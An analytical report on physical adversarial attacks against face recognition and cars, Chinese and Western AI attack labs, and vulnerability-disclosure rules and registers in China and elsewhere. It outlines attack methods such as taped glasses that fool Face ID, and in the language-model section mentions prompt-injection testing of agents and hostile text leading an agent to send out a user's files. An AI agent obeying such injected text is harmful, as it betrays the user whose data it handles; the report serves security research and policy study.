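The Carnegie Mellon team published its attack on face recognition in 2016, and *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) credits it as the first physical one. The researchers printed patterned frames and stuck them onto real glasses, which three team members wore. The attack was white-box, on two models the team had trained, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The wearers avoided being recognised as themselves in 80% to 100% of photographs, depending on the person and the model. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable, working more than 85% of the time for four of the six pairings tested and about 16% for the other two. The team took all the photographs indoors, at a fixed distance and in steady light.

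Huawei's closest equivalent is *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019), which describes a rectangular paper sticker worn on a hat to stop a system from recognising the wearer. Komkov and Petiushko had full access to ArcFace, a leading public face-recognition model, and tested the sticker on ten people aged 5 to 36. ArcFace scores how similar two faces are, and in most cases the sticker lowered the score by more than 0.5. They deliberately gave no success rate, because that depends on the score a system requires for a match. Only one of the ten wearers still scored above 0.2, and the lowest threshold they mention is 0.328, so at least nine would have escaped recognition. Both researchers worked at Huawei's research centre in Moscow and at Moscow State University, so although the experiment came from a Chinese company, it is hardly an example of research in China.

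Tencent's attack on Face ID used taped glasses rather than a computed pattern. Chen and colleagues put black and white tape on ordinary glasses to imitate open eyes, then put the glasses on the phone's sleeping owner. Face ID normally checks that the owner is looking at the phone, but the researchers found that it took no depth measurements around the eyes when someone wore glasses. The taped glasses therefore passed the attention check, while the owner's real face passed the other checks. The attack required the phone and its unconscious owner, but not the model's parameters. The researchers demonstrated it by unlocking a phone and transferring money, but they did not publish the number of trials, a success rate or a reply from Apple. They recommended that Face ID check the depth and texture of the eyes.

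RealAI's 2021 demonstration is the most worrying of the four for ordinary users, because the person wearing the printed glasses was not the phone's owner. The company reported unlocking 19 Android phones but this isn't a success rate per attempt, so we can't compare it directly with Carnegie Mellon's percentages. The demonstration shows that an idea first tested on a laboratory's own models could work on phones people had bought.

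### Do Chinese labs favour physical-world attacks?

Both Western researchers and Chinese company labs have used physical objects to attack AI systems. The first attacks with printed glasses, 3D-printed objects and altered stop signs came from American universities. Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, co-wrote three of the car papers described here, on the altered cone, the dirty road and the test of commercial sign readers. The Chinese company Baidu presented physical attacks on object detectors, but its best-known talks were about transfer attacks on cloud image services, which involve no physical object.

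A proper test would compare the share of each side's attack research that uses real objects, rather than the number of physical attacks. Chinese organisations contributed to about one and a half times as many papers on adversarial machine learning as American ones from 2019 to 2024, so we'd expect them to publish more physical attacks even if they had no preference for them. No published survey seems to sort physical attacks by the authors' affiliations, and a few famous demonstrations can't replace one.

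The evidence better supports a split between security companies, which attacked products on sale, and universities, which mostly started with models they could inspect. The American company McAfee fits this pattern, as do the Chinese labs Keen, Xuanwu and RealAI. Tricking a Tesla or a phone attracts more attention than fooling a research model, which may be why people associate the Chinese labs with this kind of work.

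### Language models and agents

The labs' recent work has moved further from physical objects. Zhuque's main tool, A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard), scans the software around AI models for known flaws and can also test how models respond to hostile prompts. 360 has also reported on flaws in the software used to run language models.

Attacks on language models avoid most of the problems that make physical attacks hard, because text normally reaches the model exactly as the attacker wrote it, with no printer, camera or weather to distort it. But the surrounding text can vary, so the string that Tencent's Xuanwu Lab presented in 2025 has to work in many prompts, much as a printed pattern has to work from many angles.

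Testing an AI agent also takes far fewer resources. Wang and colleagues made 90 drives past altered signs and could not have made many more, whereas Zhuque ran its prompt-injection test on DeepSeek Harness 14,560 times. That many runs can give precise success rates for DeepSeek Harness, but the rates may not apply to other agents, which may have different defences.

Visitors to the 2023 red-teaming event at DEF CON produced a similar amount of data, but they typed their requests directly to the models, so the data is of little use for studying hostile text hidden in what an agent reads.

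## Disclosure rules, vulnerability registers and standards documents

When a lab finds a flaw in an AI product, such as a bug that lets an outsider take over a server through the program running its AI models, local rules affect whom the lab can tell and when. Under coordinated disclosure, the usual Western practice, researchers tell the maker privately and publish after a fix or an agreed delay. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally allows 90 days.

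Vulnerability disclosure is mostly a matter of custom. The international standard, sold in Britain as BSI's *Information technology. Security techniques. Vulnerability disclosure*, gives makers guidelines on receiving reports and announcing fixes. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that nobody in the United States can force a finder to report a flaw to the organisations that issue CVE numbers, which security teams worldwide use to identify known software flaws. Europe has more law on disclosure. HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, cites a Dutch act that provides for a national coordinator for disclosure. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires makers, from September 2026, to report flaws within 24 hours, but only those that attackers are already exploiting.

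China's regulations on managing security vulnerabilities in network products, the RMSV, took effect on 1 September 2021. They change almost every step:

| Step | Usual Western practice | RMSV |
|---|---|---|
| Finder tells the maker | Expected by custom | Encouragement, but no duty |
| Maker tells the government | Usually no duty before attackers exploit the flaw | Duty to tell the industry ministry, MIIT, within two days |
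| Finder tells anyone else abroad | Finder's choice | Ban while the flaw is undisclosed |
| Finder publishes | After a fix or an agreed delay | After a fix, or earlier through MIIT and the police ministry |
| Finder releases attack code | Common after a fix | Ban on tools made specifically for harmful use |

Duan and Xie (2021) write in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, that the publication rules cover talks and contests as well as websites. During major national events, nobody may publish a flaw without the police ministry's approval. A product maker that refuses to correct a breach, or whose breach has serious consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The range for finders is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

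### Who has to report

Lawyers and analysts disagree about who the two-day duty covers. Duan and Xie apply it only to companies that provide a product. In their reading, a company that only runs the product on its network must check and repair the flaw, and other people may report it to the state if they wish. HackerOne's English text, *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021), uses the verb "encourages" in Article 6. But Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, applies the same two-day deadline to network operators. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter from a commission that advises the US Congress, claims that researchers must submit everything they find.

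The disagreement may matter less than it seems for a flaw in a product sold in China. The finder can't publish the flaw before it is fixed or tell anyone abroad except the maker, so the maker is the obvious one to tell, and it must then report the flaw to MIIT. Cary and Del Rosso accept that the rules don't expressly require independent researchers to report, but still call the result "near total collection". A foreign maker that does no business in China would not have to report to MIIT.

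Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, raised a different objection in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. If other governments copied the two-day rule, each would hold a store of unfixed flaws that its enemies could steal.

The best-known test of the rules came within three months. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a flaw in Log4j, the foundation's free library for recording what a program does. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a short piece of text, and a huge number of programs used Log4j. Apache had released a fix by 10 December. MIIT said it had learned of the flaw only on 9 December, from other organisations. Later that month it suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing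 threat information. Alibaba Cloud said it hadn't realised at first how serious the flaw was and had failed to share the information in time.

Alibaba Cloud didn't make Log4j, and the rules allow a finder to tell a foreign maker about a flaw. The case therefore suggests that MIIT expected a company to report a flaw it had found in someone else's product, which is how Cary and Del Rosso read it. But Alibaba Cloud was also an official partner and ran Log4j in its own services, so the case is weak evidence about what MIIT expects of an independent researcher. The suspension doesn't seem to have done lasting damage. In November 2026, Alibaba Cloud and 360 were among 18 flaw-collecting platforms that signed a code of conduct led by MIIT's platform, according to IT之家's *360、阿里云等首批 18 家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026).

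### Where the reports go

MIIT must share what it receives with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response centre. CNCERT/CC runs its own database, whose partners can see reports. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another is Topsec, a military contractor they connect to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

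The law itself doesn't mention an intelligence service. Cary told The World (2024) that it was as if American companies had to report flaws to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and the CIA and NSA then became partners in CISA's database.

This is good evidence that intelligence officers can get the reports, but the evidence that they use them is less direct. A Chinese public database of flaws in industrial control systems published a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020 and ten in 2022, so many reports may be going somewhere else. Microsoft saw Chinese state hackers using more previously unknown flaws after the rules took effect and thought the rules were the likely cause, though it had less than a year of data. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found signs that CNNVD, a database that the Ministry of State Security runs, was holding back serious flaws while state hackers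 used them.

Benincasa's ETH Zurich study reaches a similar conclusion from hacking contests. Insurance Journal describes leaked chats from i-Soon, a Chinese security contractor, in which employees discussed a request to the police ministry for flaws found at the Tianfu Cup, China's replacement for the Pwn2Own contest. In *From World Champions to State Assets*, published by War on the Rocks, Benincasa argues that Chinese cyber-espionage depends on a fairly small pool of elite civilian hackers. If so, reports from a few company labs could be more useful to the state than thousands from everyone else.

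Chinese authorities describe the rules as defensive. The stated aim is to standardise how people discover, report, repair and publish flaws, and to prevent security risks, according to The Hacker News' *China Vulnerability Disclosure Program* (2021). The ministry similarly said its 2019 draft was meant to strengthen vulnerability management, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2019).

The defensive explanation has some merit. Cary and Del Rosso concede that if Chinese security companies can read the reports, they can learn to detect an attack before a fix exists, which would be an advantage over the American system. The pair couldn't confirm that companies have this access. The defensive and offensive explanations are also compatible, because the same early report could help both a defender and an attacker.

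### Is an adversarial example a vulnerability?

The server bug clearly counts as a vulnerability, but it is much less clear whether a sticker that fools a car's camera or a string of text that takes control of a language model also counts.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that AI models should almost never get CVE numbers. The company proposes two tests: whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it. In NVIDIA's view, an adversarial example usually fails both tests, because the model is applying its parameters as trained and every similar model has the same weakness.

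Nvidia compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a field such as a website's search box. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the website that passed the commands along. Likewise, if hostile text makes an AI agent send out a user's files, any CVE number should be assigned to the agent program that allowed it. Nvidia allows one possible exception for a model deliberately poisoned during training, because the hidden behaviour is then in a particular set of files that users can identify and replace.

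This makes sense for CVE numbers, which exist mainly to tell people what to patch. But it is a convenient position for a company that releases models, and it means nobody has to record a weakness anywhere if it affects every similar model and no application can fully block it.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues tried to fill that gap in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which covers many kinds of flaws in general-purpose AI, including harmful behaviour that no attacker caused. They propose a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared system that would pass each report to all the developers it concerns. They want the shared system because a prompt that defeats one company's model often defeats others.

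A researcher in China who sent an undisclosed weakness to a foreign clearing house would seem to break the RMSV, at least if the weakness counts as a flaw in a network product. The RMSV lets a finder send such a flaw abroad only to the product's maker.

The rules also make publication depend on a fix. Adversarial examples lack one, so on a strict reading a lab could never publish an example that worked on a commercial product. Tesla, for example, told Keen that the lab's lane attack wasn't a real-world concern. Yet Tencent's Xuanwu Lab presented its attack string at Black Hat in 2025, four years after the rules took effect. The authorities may not regard a weakness shared by many open models as a product flaw, but no published ruling seems to settle the question.

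### China's two registers for AI flaws

In 2023, Cary and Del Rosso counted five specialised databases under MIIT's platform, for general network products, industrial systems, Chinese-made government software, connected cars and mobile apps, but none for AI. In December 2025, CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, opened an AI database, CAIVD, under the ministry's guidance.

CAIVD's stated scope is AI products, so it avoids part of the argument about models. It can list a chatbot that leaks files after reading a hostile web page without deciding whether the model or the surrounding software was at fault. Chinese testers recorded model weaknesses as flaws in the 2025 crowd test, before CAIVD opened.

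CNNVD also has an AI vulnerability library. In September 2026 it named its first support units, including 360, which was recognized for finding and reporting AI flaws, according to 新浪财经's *360首批入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库优秀技术支撑单位* (2026). The security company Venustech announced that it was also on the list (启明星辰, 2026).

CNNVD sets quotas for the support units of its main database. In 2023, a company in the top tier had to employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the 151 companies then in the scheme together had to supply at least 1,955 flaws a year. If the AI library works the same way, 360 has a direct obligation to a body run by state intelligence, separate from any obligation under the RMSV.

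### What foreign makers still hear

Chinese labs still report flaws to foreign companies. Tencent Zhuque Lab says that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft have publicly acknowledged its help, as have open-source projects including Linux and Hugging Face.

360 makes similar claims, despite being on the American export blacklist. Its founder said Microsoft had recognised three flaws it found, including a ten-year-old flaw in Excel, according to CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026). The company also found 13 flaws in Flowise, a platform for building AI applications. The maintainers had confirmed 12 and fixed five by June 2026, according to 财经网's *360发布AI安全报告* (2026), which is company publicity. More recently, 360 said it had found flaws in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code and had pressed makers to fix what it found, according to 徐's *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例* (2026).

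Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, goes further and keeps a public ledger, *披露账本*. In August 2026 it listed 2,436 flaws across 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them high-severity or critical. Only 53 were public. Responsible finders everywhere keep flaws private until there is a fix, so the low number isn't suspicious in itself, and a running total at least lets outsiders see how much is still unpublished.

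Five of the six recent entries on the ledger's front page have both a CVE number and a CNNVD number. CNNVD also copies flaws that are already public elsewhere, so these numbers don't prove that Z.ai reports to state intelligence or show who learned of a flaw first. A credit from Microsoft proves that Microsoft received a report, but the Chinese government may also have received one. Foreign makers clearly still receive reports from Chinese labs, but we can't tell how many flaws the labs don't report to them. Cary and Del Rosso know of one foreign company that complied with the rules and then saw reports from China fall significantly.

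### Attack research in standards documents

The 2019 white paper from TC260, the standards committee, lists 29 institutions as authors, including Baidu, Huawei, 360, Alibaba, Tencent, IBM's Chinese arm and the military contractor Topsec. Its chapter on risks starts by describing research on attacks, covering adversarial examples, poisoned training data, stolen models and attacks on the underlying system.

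Some of the TC260 white paper's material comes directly from Western research. It cites Eykholt and colleagues for a stop sign that a "real-time target detection system" mistook for a speed limit sign. This overstates the result, which came from classifiers the researchers had built themselves. Other passages are consistent with the work of Chinese company labs. For example, the white paper warns that Chinese security companies have repeatedly found flaws in TensorFlow and Caffe, and 360 reported flaws in both frameworks.

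Attacks can also lead to more specific requirements. The white paper lists a TC260 standard for smart door locks meant to counter faked biometrics and "Tesla coil attacks", which use a burst of electromagnetic interference to open a lock. Its recommendations, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper, Section 5* (2024), call for standards to follow security incidents and give priority to seven planned documents, including one on the security of open-source AI frameworks.

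TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, according to SESEC's *Landscape of AI Security Standards in China* (2025), a survey from a European project that follows Chinese standards. Version 2.0, published a year later, sorts risks into those built into the technology, those that arise when people use it, and wider effects on society. Adversarial attacks are in the first group. The framework uses broad categories and doesn't credit particular experiments, so nobody can trace a passage to Keen's stickers or RealAI's glasses.

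The closest American document to the Chinese white paper is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated in March 2025. It covers mostly the same topics in far more technical detail. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life cycle. For models that classify or predict, the main types are evasion (which includes adversarial examples), poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative models, they are supply-chain attacks, hostile prompts typed by the user, and prompt injection through material the model reads.

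Two of this document's six authors also came from industry. Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson were from Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco bought in 2024, and Anderson had previously worked on machine-learning security at Microsoft.

#### Does a listed company shape the text?

The white paper lists 29 institutions as authors but doesn't identify which chapters each one wrote. The clearest evidence of company input is an appendix of nine case studies, where Baidu, 360, Alibaba, Huawei and IBM each describe their own work. Tencent is listed as an author but has no case study, so by this measure its input is less visible than IBM's.

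Tsinghua's case study shows how a contributor might try to gain influence. It presents RealSafe as a platform that could largely meet the needs of future security testing for standards. If TC260 had adopted it for such testing, Tsinghua's choice of attacks would have affected which models passed. But a pitch in an appendix isn't evidence that TC260 adopted it. To show influence, we'd need drafts, comments from members, or a requirement that matches only one company's method.

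By that standard, the evidence for company influence is stronger in the American case. Two company employees among six named authors probably had more influence over the text than one institution among 29. But neither document is binding, and two documents are too few to show which country's labs are generally closer to standards bodies.

#### CAICT's several jobs

The Chinese labs' ties to official bodies are easier to see in testing and certification than in drafting. CAICT does research, helps oversee MIIT's platform for reporting flaws, runs CAIVD and tests companies' products. In October 2026 it published the first results of an evaluation of AI agents that look for software flaws. 360's system was the first in the country to pass, meeting 12 requirements on variety of targets, complexity of tasks, automation and accuracy, according to 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026).

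A month earlier, 360 was one of the first six companies to receive a top-level certificate for AI security services from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which runs the state vulnerability register CNNVD, according to 财经网's *360首批获得国家级人工智能安全一级资质* (2026), another piece of company publicity. 360 was therefore reporting flaws to CNNVD while holding a certificate from its operator, which gives the company a commercial reason to stay on good terms with its official partners, whatever the law requires.

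Western bodies also combine roles. NIST wrote the attack taxonomy, maintains the US National Vulnerability Database and has a centre that tests AI models. MITRE runs both the CVE programme and ATLAS. American companies, however, have no general duty to give the government details of unfixed flaws in their products within two days.
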